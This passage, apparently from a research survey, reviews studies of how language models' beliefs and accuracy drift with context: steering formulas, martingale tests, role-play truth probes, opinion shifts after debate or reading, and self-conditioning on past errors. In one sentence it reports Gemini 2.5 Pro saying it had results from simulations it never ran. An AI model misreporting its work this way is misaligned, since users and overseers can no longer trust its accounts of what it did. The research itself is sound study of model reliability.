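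With testimony, by contrast, a listener who partly trusts a speaker becomes more confident that the claim is true. The two effects can occur together, as in Bovens and Hartmann's model, but they lead to different predictions. A model that believes a wrong date should change its answers to questions that depend on that date, such as the age of a photograph, while a model that has inferred that the speaker is careless should also make more mistakes about other bridges. Researchers have found that models make more errors when their context contains their own earlier errors, a tendency known as self-conditioning.

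Inferring what kind of speaker wrote the earlier text can help a model predict what comes next, but it can be a poor guide to answering a question. Someone who asks an assistant when a bridge opened wants the date, not an imitation of whoever wrote the previous replies. If the assistant did write them, its mistakes are evidence that it is unreliable about bridges, so it should be less confident in its next answer, but it has no reason to choose an answer it thinks is wrong.

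### How examples accumulate

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned the latent-concept view into a formula and compared it with models' behaviour. They used sets of 1,000 questions, each asking whether the model would make a certain statement. Each set describes a persona, such as someone interested in science or someone who believes that life has no meaning. The persona would answer "yes" to half of the questions and "no" to the rest, so a model cannot match the persona just by agreeing. The researchers put up to 128 questions in the context, with the persona's answers, and measured the probability that the model would answer a new question as the persona would.

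They treat this probability, p, as the model's belief that the persona is the one speaking. Their formula is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

N is the number of examples, and b is the prior log-odds of the persona, before any examples. The weight of the examples depends on γ, while α reduces the effect of each further example. The term a·m is the effect of steering, in which researchers add a vector with strength m to the model's internal activations. Without steering, m is zero.

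If the examples were independent evidence, each would add the same amount to the log-odds, and α would be zero. Bigelow and colleagues include the discount because, in earlier experiments, models gained less from each additional example, following a power law. If the benefit of the nth example is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, the total over N examples grows roughly as $N^{1-\alpha}$.

With b = −6, γ = 1, α = 0.5 and no steering, the log-odds are −6 + √N, which reaches zero at N = 36. Past this crossover point, the persona is more probable than the model's usual character. If every example counted in full, the crossover would come after 6 examples.

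| Examples | Log-odds | Probability of the persona | Probability if every example counted in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 4 | −4 | 2% | 12% |
| 16 | −2 | 12% | over 99.9% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 64 | 2 | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 4 | 98% | over 99.9% |

The probability follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against $N^{1-\alpha}$. It barely moves at first, rises fastest around 50 percent and then levels off, although the log-odds increase at a constant rate. Someone who tested this model with ten examples would see the persona's answer about 6 percent of the time, and might wrongly conclude that examples have little effect. This slow start also helps explain how people can misuse very long prompts.

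To steer a model, Bigelow and colleagues used the subtraction method that Kumar and Chopra applied to source cues, here comparing answers that fit the persona with answers that don't. They assume that models represent each concept as a direction in their activations, and that moving the activations along this direction changes the log-odds of the concept in proportion. Steering then adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the context contains, which is why they describe it as a change of prior. The crossover point becomes

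$$N^* = \left[-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

In the example above, if a is 2, steering with strength 1 lowers the crossover from 36 examples to 16, and steering with strength −1 raises it to 64. The word "prior" is partly an interpretation. A constant added to the log-odds could equally represent an extra piece of evidence that is always present, since the formula is the same in either case.

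### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the parameters a, b, γ and α to part of their data and predicted the results for steering strengths they had left out. For five personas that Llama-3.1-8B normally avoids, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98, and the correlation for crossover points was 0.97. Two other models of similar size gave nearly the same results, except that the correlation for crossover points was lower for Qwen-2.5-7B, at 0.91. The larger Llama-3.1-70B also reached 0.98 and took on the personas after only a few examples. The fit was weaker, at 0.87, for personas that the model already leaned towards, such as one with an interest in music.

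In another task, the model labeled sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative after seeing examples with the labels switched. It learned the switched labels, though it needed many more examples than for the personas, and the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with its behaviour. The model learned the pattern without believing what the labels literally state, since it has to recognize good news as good news to apply the switched labels consistently.

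A correlation of 0.98 is less impressive than it sounds, because many smooth S-shaped curves would fit such data closely, and predicting the result for one steering strength is easy when the fitted data include slightly weaker and stronger ones. The formula also describes averages over many random sequences of examples better than single responses. It covers only a choice between two concepts, and every example pointed to the same one, so the experiments don't show how models weigh mixed evidence. Very strong steering pushed the models towards answering at random, and steering had no clear effect in Phi-4-mini, another small model.

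Whether models should discount later examples depends on where the examples come from. Independent examples deserve full weight, and a model with an α of 0.5 would learn from them far too slowly. But similar answers from one speaker partly repeat one another, so later ones should add less. The formula depends only on the number of examples. Researchers would have to vary how much the examples repeat one another to find out whether models discount for the right reason.

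### The martingale tests

A formula can fit well without the model following Bayes' rule. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, looked for a more direct test in the martingale property, the principle that a rational reasoner's expected future belief equals their present one. They imagine a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and has a language model make up the other 50, one at a time, to help it decide whether to stop early. The invented patients contain no information beyond the 50 real ones and the model's background knowledge. In a single run they may make the drug look better or worse, but averaged over many runs they should change nothing. If z₁ to zₙ are the real results, the model should therefore make the same prediction for the next patient as for one k places later:

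$$p(z_{n+1}=z \mid z_1,\dots,z_n) = p(z_{n+k}=z \mid z_1,\dots,z_n).$$

If the average does change, the model has in effect created knowledge from nothing, which Falck and colleagues call an introspective hallucination.

The martingale property matters because the order of patients in a trial is irrelevant. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that, under mild conditions, predictions that ignore order are those of a Bayesian reasoner with some prior. All such predictions have the martingale property, so a model that lacks it is not Bayesian, though the property alone is not enough to make a model Bayesian.

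Falck and colleagues tested several models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, on simple data such as coin tosses. Given 50 real tosses, most models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more frequent when they generated 100. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a list of patients with and without a symptom and a disease. The researchers conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

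These results rule out exact Bayesian inference but not a rough approximation to it. Falck and colleagues point out that small lapses accumulate. A model with a 1 percent chance of a lapse at each step has a 22 percent chance of at least one lapse in 25 steps and a 63 percent chance in 100. They therefore focused on short sequences and large deviations. All the models they tested are now old.

A model can also pass the test while making a serious error, as the deluded player in Ortega and colleagues' box game would. If a model invents coin tosses and learns from them as if they were real, its average estimate across runs can stay the same while each run settles on an arbitrary value unsupported by any real toss. A researcher can run the model many times and use the spread of the results to measure its uncertainty, but a model in a conversation has only one run.

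Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, examined a similar process in ordinary question answering by having Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with all its previous answers in the context. On a common-sense question, the average probabilities changed over about the first five answers and then levelled off. But on a set of common-sense questions, the answers the model favoured over the whole sequence were right 50 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent when it answered each question once. When the researchers started the context with five answers that the model had given independently, accuracy returned to 78 percent. Kim and colleagues stress that the martingale property makes a model's beliefs consistent but does not make them correct.

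The positive martingale scores that He and colleagues found are a sign that models were entrenching their existing views. When a prompt asked for critical thinking, the average score fell only from 0.075 to 0.072. The researchers also had two copies of a model debate forecasting questions from opposite sides. The score was negative in 12 of these 18 tests, and the researchers could not distinguish it from zero in any of them. Debate may therefore work better than a prompt for critical thinking, though not for every type of question. In debates about whether a conference would accept a paper, all 18 scores were positive.

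### Order, reasoning and explicit calculation

Independent pieces of evidence should have the same combined effect in any order. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that large models' beliefs roughly followed Bayes' rule when assessing the case for convicting a defendant, but that order mattered. When weak evidence followed strong evidence, the probability of conviction fell sharply, even if the prompt asked the model to follow Bayes' rule. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) argues that models behave like Bayesians only on average over different orders of the context. A user's conversation happens in only one order, so the model may not behave like a Bayesian in that conversation.

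Long conversations are another problem. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that, early in a game, beliefs read from models' activations followed Bayes' rule more closely than the models' stated beliefs did, but the models updated less well as the game went on. *BayesBench* (2026) found that larger models were better at inferring hidden facts from evidence spread over several turns, and that participating in the exchange could bias how models combined the evidence.

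Models that reason before answering do much better. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) built an artificial science called ProteinWorld, in which a model must use the results of up to six experiments to work out which of eight invented proteins it has. The prompt gives every probability needed, so the researchers could compare the model's answer with the exact one. In a second test, a game of twenty questions about animals, they checked whether a model's beliefs were consistent with its own judgments of how well each answer fitted each animal.

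Without reasoning, all five models departed from Bayes' rule in both tests. Their final probability for the right answer was at least 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact probabilities in ProteinWorld, and Gemma-4-31B did as well as the ideal Bayesian. In twenty questions, it stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. In a harder version of ProteinWorld that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the difficulty but reported results from simulations it had never run. When it could run Python code, it wrote a proper simulation and matched the ideal Bayesian.

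These results show that a model can carry out Bayesian inference as a calculation. But Xie and colleagues' theory is about how a model weighs concepts within a single prediction, and the tests without reasoning are closer to that. ProteinWorld also supplies information that conversations lack. An assistant isn't told how often a particular user gets dates wrong, so even if it reasons correctly, it could be starting from a bad estimate.

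Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of related events and looked for contradictions, such as probabilities of 60 and 50 percent for two outcomes that cannot both happen. When they asked about the events in separate conversations, almost every model broke each rule of probability in more than half of the cases. Within one conversation, Gemma-4-31B did so in only 1 of 30 cases. Researchers who compare a model's stated beliefs with and without a context are also comparing separate conversations, so part of the difference may come from this inconsistency rather than from the context.

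### Playing a character and believing what it says

If a model can infer a speaker from its context, it may voice that speaker's opinions without holding them. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with 15 characters: ten historical figures, such as Charles Darwin, and five typical people of some era. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and 120 false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

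The researchers measured the model's internal view with truth probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to separate true statements from false ones by the activations they produce in a model. They scaled the probe scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They also presented each of the character's false beliefs as something the model had said, and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree."

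Given only a prompt describing the character, Llama 3.3 70B answered every question about its identity in character. The researchers also tried giving it up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, without the character's name, and fine-tuning it on 300 in-character answers. None of these methods changed the truth scores much, and even fine-tuning raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. When challenged, the fine-tuned model defended 14.2 percent of these beliefs, compared with 64.9 percent of the true statements that the character would also have accepted. With prompts or examples, the model defended the false beliefs even less often. A general readiness to back down cannot explain the difference between false and true statements. The model often retracted a claim while still speaking as the character.

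The role still had a small effect. The fine-tuned model defended only 0.5 percent of the false statements the character would have rejected, and the probes also slightly favoured the character's own errors. More intensive training had larger effects. In Open Character Training, a model learns from a written account of the character's outlook and then from its own descriptions of itself in that role. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice, which is known to cause emergent misalignment, or misbehaviour in unrelated areas. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B.

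| Training | Rise in truth score | Defends the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim in a later question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Fine-tuning on bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is only roughly comparable with the others because it concerns different claims and its truth score comes from falsehoods about historical atrocities. All three rows involve changes to the model's weights. A conversation can supply only prompts and examples, and these changed the model's internal view least.

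Truth probes are imperfect, and Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may detect how plausible or coherent a statement is. The probe scores did agree with the results of the challenges, but only weakly. When challenged, the model defended about 7 percent of statements with fairly low truth scores and about 27 percent of those with fairly high scores.

### Truth representations that change during a conversation

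Another experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the activations of Gemma 3 27B that separated right from wrong answers to yes-or-no questions. When a user announced that it was "opposite day" and the context showed a few reversed answers, right and wrong answers switched sides along this direction. The direction may therefore have tracked the answer the model was supposed to give. To correct for this, the researchers looked for a new direction along which the answers did not switch sides on opposite day.

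They then replayed two conversations to the model. In one, an AI discusses its own consciousness, and in the other, one describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. For questions on the conversation's topic, even the improved direction flipped. The model's accuracy fell from 86 to 36 percent on the consciousness questions and from 78 percent to zero on the chakra questions. On general questions, most of them about basic science, accuracy fell only from 99 to 95 percent, and the direction changed little.

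Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role. In a scripted argument between two AIs about whether they are conscious, the model's representations switched back and forth depending on which AI was speaking. No new evidence between turns could justify the switches. A science fiction story had a much weaker effect than a conversation in which the model itself seemed to have made the claims. But it made little difference whether the model had produced the conversation or the researchers had replayed one from elsewhere. Larger models changed more than smaller ones.

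This interpretation brings the results of the two experiments closer together, and general knowledge remained mostly intact in both. Their results still differ on whether a role can change how a model represents the truth of claims that belong to that role. The topics may explain part of the difference, because the nature of light is a settled question and a model's consciousness is not. The contexts also differed, since Lampinen and colleagues used extended dialogues in which the AI gradually commits to a position. Nobody has yet applied both methods to the same conversations. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) adds that context usually moves the representations of true and false statements further apart, and that relevant context mostly changes them more than random text does.

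The shifting directions are also a problem for the idea that steering changes a model's prior. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, steering adds the same amount to the log-odds in any context. But Lampinen and colleagues found that the same intervention could have opposite effects on a model's answers at different points in a conversation. The formula may hold for a uniform list of examples but fail in a dialogue where the model's role changes.

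A person can accept a claim as a premise for a story or a role without believing it. If a model has only accepted a claim in this way, it should drop the claim when the role ends. Lampinen and colleagues tested something like this by adding an exchange to the chakra conversation in which the AI criticizes its earlier behaviour. The model's representations moved back towards the facts, but by less than they had shifted during the argument between the two AIs.

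## Measured changes in opinion and accuracy over long conversations

A model's answers can drift as its context grows, and playing a role is only one possible reason. Researchers have measured drift in opinions by asking a model the same questions before and after a long exchange, and drift in accuracy by counting its mistakes over the course of a task with known answers. Changes in opinion are harder to interpret because the new opinion may be better.

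### Opinions before and after a long task

Geng and colleagues measured belief shifts in six models. They published the results in November 2025, and most of the models now have successors.

In the debate task, two models from different families argued about 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries. The safety queries were requests that one model had accepted and the other had refused. In the persuasion task, one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's mind with one of five techniques, such as presenting facts or encouraging empathy.

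The other two tasks had no opponent. In the reading task, a model summarized one of 14 political works, half conservative and half progressive, each cut off at 80,000 words. In the research task, it searched the web for information about the same works. Before and after each task, it answered 51 questions about whether to support or oppose policies such as stricter gun laws. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed.

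| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 9.5 |

GPT-5 changed more than half of its answers after a debate but almost none after web research. The research agents mostly kept short excerpts and summaries, partly because of copyright restrictions, so they saw much less of each work than the models that read it. Grok 4's results after reading ranged from 13.7 percent for Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex* to 51.0 percent for Roger Scruton's *Conservatism*. Answers generally moved towards the politics of the work, and conservative works had more effect, probably because the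 models started out mostly progressive and had further to move towards them.

During persuasion, most of the change in the models' stated opinions came in the first few rounds. Their choices of tools, which the researchers used as a second measure, kept changing as the conversation grew. For the reading task, the researchers compared extracts of 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens from four works. Longer extracts from the conservative works generally produced larger shifts. With the progressive works, opinions either shifted early or hardly shifted.

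The tool choices are hard to interpret. In one scenario the model works at a border checkpoint and must approve or deny an applicant whose documents are missing. Another model classified a denial as support for stricter immigration controls, but an officer with no view on immigration might also deny the applicant. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed between 23 and 33 percent of its choices after each of the 14 works, whatever their politics, which looks more like a steady rate of inconsistency than a response to what it had read. Grok 4 did respond to the content, changing 59 to 70 percent of its choices after four of the conservative works and no more than about 23 percent after any progressive one.

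### When a changed answer is a mistake

The share of changed answers is a poor measure of how far beliefs moved. Suppose one model is 55 percent in favour of a policy and reads an argument against it with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. It should drop to 45 percent, which would flip its answer. Another model is 95 percent in favour and reads a stronger argument against the policy, with a ratio of 9. It should drop to 68 percent, which is a larger change but would leave its answer the same.

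Geng and colleagues also asked for ratings from 0 to 100, and the results sometimes differed from those for the support-or-oppose answers. After the progressive works, Grok 4 changed about a fifth of its support-or-oppose answers, but its average rating moved by at most 1.2 points for any of them. After Scruton's book, the shift was large on both measures, with the average rating moving by 54.4 points.

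Large shifts can also be reasonable. If a model is 70 percent sure of one answer and learns that an equally reliable model with separate grounds is 70 percent sure of the opposite, the evidence cancels out and it should be 50 percent sure of each. If forced to choose, it might then change its answer half the time. It is less clear that this holds for moral dilemmas, where nobody can check which model is more reliable. On the safety queries, Claude often refused and tended to persuade its opponent that the request might be harmful. If the request was harmful, the opponent was right to change its answer.

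There is a stronger case that the shifts after reading were mistakes. Most of the works are famous, and the models had probably read them, or a good deal about them, during training. A model's starting opinion would then already reflect Scruton's arguments, and shifting again after reading them would count them twice. Even a reader new to Scruton's book would expect it to defend conservatism, and by the martingale property should not expect to end up more conservative merely because it does. Only arguments that are better than expected should move the reader to the right. In the models' defence, they may remember a book's arguments only vaguely from training.

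To find out which parts of a text mattered, the researchers blanked out the sentences closest in meaning to each of ten questions. Grok 4 changed 90.0 percent of its answers whether it read three conservative works in full, read them without the 200 closest sentences, or read only those 200 sentences. DeepSeek V3.1 changed far fewer answers and showed no consistent pattern. Grok 4 may therefore have responded to the text's general outlook, which either part would reveal. The researchers made this more likely by asking for the passages that "fully capture the spirit of the document". A model that has just written such a summary may continue in the same spirit without having been convinced.

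Geng and colleagues report no condition in which a model answered the same question twice with nothing in between. They tested whether the average share of changed answers was greater than zero, but a share can't be negative, so any randomness in the answers would put it above zero. GPT-5 changed only 1.7 percent of its answers on political opinions after research, which limits how much randomness can explain for those opinions. No result sets a similar limit for the debates, for which the researchers chose questions that models disagreed on. Answers to such questions may be the least stable.

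### Controls that separate learning from drift

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, added a missing control to experiments on debates about factual questions by measuring how often a model changes its answer when it reconsiders alone. Five copies of GPT-4o answered multiple-choice questions, and the researchers kept the questions on which the copies disagreed. Each copy then answered again under three separate conditions. Copies changed their answers in 37.0 percent of cases after reconsidering alone, 46.9 percent after seeing the other copies' answers, and 50.6 percent after also seeing their reasoning. The last figure alone would therefore overstate the effect of debate, because many of the changes happen without it.

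This baseline varies a lot, so a baseline from one experiment can't be subtracted from the results of another. On the same kind of test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9 percent of its answers with no input from others, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1 percent. On a different set of questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8 percent when told to answer again and 16.7 percent when told to reconsider.

Because the questions had right answers, Hao and colleagues could also check whether the changes were improvements. In 960 cases, a copy kept its answer when reconsidering alone but adopted another copy's answer after seeing it. Of these changes, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

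When the researchers controlled what the other four copies appeared to say, accuracy rose from 14.0 percent with one correct answer among the four to 89.2 percent with three. Copies of one model share most of their knowledge and many of their mistakes, so agreement among three of them is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent sources. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports that Claude Opus was better at changing its own verdicts than other models' verdicts, by 15 to 57 percentage points in most conditions. A copy of a model is the adviser least likely to have new information, but it may produce arguments that persuade the model.

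Researchers can also measure when a model changes its answer. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) had models answer immediately after reading another model's message, before writing any reasoning. In Qwen3.5-9B, 65.4 percent of the changes that followed a debate were already in place at that point, compared with 22.3 percent of the changes after solitary reflection. The reasoning written afterwards can't have caused those changes, though the model may still have weighed the argument while reading it.

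For opinions, with no answer key, an experimenter can compare how a model responds to several versions of the same history.

| Version of the history | What a model that weighs evidence correctly would do |
|---|---|
| Nothing added, same question again | Give the same answer |
| Irrelevant text of the same length | Give the same answer |
| Texts for both sides, in either order | Reach the same belief in both orders |
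| The same text twice, or a paraphrase of it | Move no further the second time |
| Good and bad arguments for the same conclusion | Move further for the good ones |

A model could pass any one of these tests and still give evidence the wrong weight. For example, if it overrated every argument by the same factor, the order of the arguments would not affect its final opinion. The last test can detect this error only if the experimenter knows how strong the arguments are, as in studies of testimony that use urn games or invented forecasters.

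*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested how earlier verdicts in the context affect a model's next judgment. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged whether a piece of code was ready for use, a comment was appropriate, or a meal was healthy. Before each judgment, the context held 5 to 50 verdicts on other items, mostly "yes" or mostly "no". A verdict on one meal is no evidence about the next, but these histories changed the probability of "no" by about five percentage points on average. The effect was about twice as large when a model had been unsure to begin with. Five earlier verdicts had as much effect as 50, and their position in the history made no difference. The direction of the effect is less certain, because Temkit interprets the average score of −0.054 as movement towards the prevailing verdict, but by the paper's own formula a negative score means movement away from it.

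In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) took real programming sessions, some of them thousands of steps long, and interrupted copies of them with unrelated questions, such as what the model's favourite programming language was. As a control, they used meaningless filler of equal length. A model would typically say that it had no preferences in a fresh chat or after filler, but after a real session it might name Python. When they tested one session on 23 models, 17 moved away from their usual assistant manner by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The change was often there at the first point they measured, and sessions from unrelated projects had a similar effect. These results show a change in the models' manner, which is not the same as a change in their beliefs about the world.

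Other researchers have built tests around the same distinctions. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) keeps a political question fixed and changes only the user's biography, so any shift in the model's answer towards the user's politics can't be due to the user's arguments. *BeliefShift* (2026), a benchmark for long conversations, has a separate track for changes of mind that new evidence justifies.

### Opinion changes in newer models

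Nobody appears to have repeated Geng and colleagues' experiment on the models of late 2026. In the closest study, *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had committees of two or three models debate 50 political and social questions. The members included three versions of GPT-5.6. Between 92.2 and 96.6 percent of their final choices matched their first ones. What they said about each other depended heavily on their instructions. They reported strong agreement in 70.7 to 96.3 percent of replies when told to be friendly, and in 9.5 to 19.3 percent when told to be hostile.

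The newer models look far steadier than GPT-5, but the experiments differ too much for a direct comparison. Geng and colleagues picked questions on which the models disagreed and assigned each model an opponent. Several of Qian's committees were each made up of copies of a single model, which probably disagreed less.

Qian also found that, when a debate had reached mild disagreement, a real argument lowered Qwen3.8-27B's endorsement of its earlier position more than filler of the same length did. After another member pushed back, the model's most likely rating of that position fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases, while its chosen option hardly changed. A small loss of confidence is a reasonable response to a modest counterargument. But once a model had stated an answer, it gave that option a probability close to 1, which is hard to justify on a contested political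 question. In the experiments with hidden and visible answers, models that could see their first answer were similarly overconfident.

Results differ when the user is persistent. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) followed ten models through 300 five-turn conversations, and the models kept the same verdict from the first turn to the last in only 31.5 percent of them. Models tended to start neutral and move towards the user's side when asked directly for their opinion, but they conceded points from the first turn when the user opened a debate. A model's steadiness in one kind of conversation is therefore a poor predictor of its steadiness in another.

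### Keeping a running total

Measuring accuracy on a simple task avoids having to judge whether a change was justified. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a prompt that listed common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the user named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first experiment, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

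Small error rates do add up over a long task. If a model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened before, the number of steps it can complete without a mistake with probability s is roughly

$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

A model that is 99 percent accurate at each step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and one that is 99.9 percent accurate has an even chance of completing 693. But the formula assumes that p stays the same, and Sinha and colleagues found that it fell as the task went on. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so an early mistake did not automatically make later turns wrong.

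To find out why accuracy fell over long conversations, "The Illusion of Diminishing Returns" replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones in the same format, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower than at the first turn, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect called self-conditioning.

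Larger models lost less accuracy as conversations grew longer. Given an error-free history, three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100. Errors in the history still lowered their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at producing the most likely continuation of a text, and that after many wrong sums, another wrong sum is likely. They describe this as a drift towards "a personality that makes errors".

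Qwen3 models trained through reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show this effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 was the same whatever the share of errors in their earlier answers, even when all of those answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce the correct answer rather than the most likely text. Earlier turns may also have influenced the models less because the software removed their old reasoning. The researchers read the reasoning and found that it did not refer to the earlier answers. Models without this training still became less accurate as errors accumulated, even when asked to reason step by step.

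Telling models to verify their previous total at each turn, and recalculate it if necessary, did not solve the problem either. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checking filled up their context and their accuracy later collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

A sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns, worked better. In Gemma 3 12B, performance improved significantly as the window became smaller, and the model kept going for longer. This works because the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past. The method would not work for a task in which turn 90 depends on something the user said at turn 3. It also can't repair a total that is already wrong, since the wrong total is in the most recent turn.

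Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in other researchers' records of failed attempts at more realistic tasks. They judged that something like self-conditioning was involved in about 20 percent of failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33 percent on WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 48 percent on ALFWorld (household tasks in text form). These estimates are rough, because an agent that repeats a bad search may be copying its own mistakes or may be unable to come up with a better search.

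### Recognizing, adding and counting

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) scored three abilities separately, since a single accuracy score can hide which one has failed. Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, processed 400 records one at a time. For each record, it had to write the number of records so far, copy a short code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead of doing the sum.

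Over 20 runs, the model never lost count. Its rate of errors in copying and adding stayed between about 0.4 and 0.5 percent per step, although Serval can't rule out a small rise. Only duplicate recognition clearly got worse. The chance of a first error of this kind rose from 0.19 percent per step in the first half of a run to 1.1 percent in the second. The model missed repeats from far back, and it increasingly reported new codes as duplicates, once in the first halves of the runs and 39 times in the second halves. It did not get worse at spotting codes it had seen 5 or 40 records earlier. The rise in duplicate-recognition errors remained when Serval counted only steps with no earlier errors of any kind in the history, though few cases were left, so self-conditioning is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

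Irrelevant text had the opposite pattern of effects. When Serval put unrelated prose and made-up codes before each record, the model lost count in all 20 runs, but its copying and adding did not clearly change. Giving the model a list of codes it had already seen helped it recognize duplicates but also made it lose count.

In another experiment, Serval changed one of the model's own past counts by adding 10. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number. This was a reasonable use of its earlier statement, because it had been told to number the records and adding one to the last count is the obvious way to do that. But all the original messages were still in the context, and the model never recounted them. When each new message included the correct count, the model returned to it within one or two steps.

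Repeating the correction worked better than giving it once. With the irrelevant blocks present, the model lost count in 15 of 20 runs. A correct reminder before every record prevented all the errors, but neutral text of the same length did not help. After a single reminder, the count stayed right for at least five steps in 8 of 15 runs and later went wrong again in 4 of those. By Bayes' rule, one exact statement from a reliable source should have been enough. The model seems to have given the reminder less weight than the number it had just written, at least in the five runs where it ignored the reminder altogether.

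These results come from one small model. Serval's counter was still correct after 400 steps, while the running totals in Sinha and colleagues' experiment went wrong within a few dozen. This is probably because adding one is easier than looking up a number and adding it.

### Conversations that take a wrong turn

Users seldom plant errors in a model's history, but they often leave out information. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete questions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one per turn. In one example, Jay wants to make 60 snowballs and can make 20 an hour. An assistant that answers at this point will say three hours. The user then adds that 2 snowballs melt every 15 minutes, so the net gain is 12 an hour and the right answer is five hours.

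Laban and colleagues found that fifteen models averaged about 90 percent when they received the whole question at once and 65 percent when it came in pieces. The drop appeared even in two-turn conversations, so long contexts were not the main problem. The models could try to answer at every turn, and the conversation ended as soon as they answered correctly, so a lack of attempts did not explain the drop either. Their best performances were only a little worse than when they received the whole question, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same question grew sharply. The study also found that models tended to guess at missing details, propose a full solution too early, and then rely too heavily on it.

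An assistant that relies on its own premature answer counts the same information twice. "Three hours" followed from the first pieces of the question and adds no information to them. Once the user mentions melting, the assistant should work out the answer again from all the pieces. To measure how much the old answer matters, an experimenter can give the model the same user messages with and without its own earlier replies. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses this design on 48 mathematics problems of the same kind.

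Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the diagnosis. They argue that the models can solve the problems but misjudge what the user wants, and report that a method for clarifying the user's intent recovers much of the loss. This fits the snowball example, where an assistant that knew more information was coming could have waited. It is also compatible with the original finding, because a model can answer too early when it misreads the user and then fail to recover because it relies too much on that answer.

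Models also differ in how badly they are affected. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) repeated the test on systems that search documents before answering. Some lost accuracy when the researchers reworded the question as a set of clues, even without a conversation. Others found the right evidence but failed to use it across turns. At least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn accuracy.

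### Persuasion, imitation and length

A model's opinions and accuracy can drift because it accepts something in its context, infers what kind of speaker it should be, or has difficulty processing a long text. The experiments with altered histories come closest to isolating each cause. Serval's model accepted a false count and worked from it. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, past mistakes lowered accuracy even though the model could look up each new number as easily as before, which suggests that it was imitating the mistakes. Accuracy also fell when the history had no errors, because of its length.

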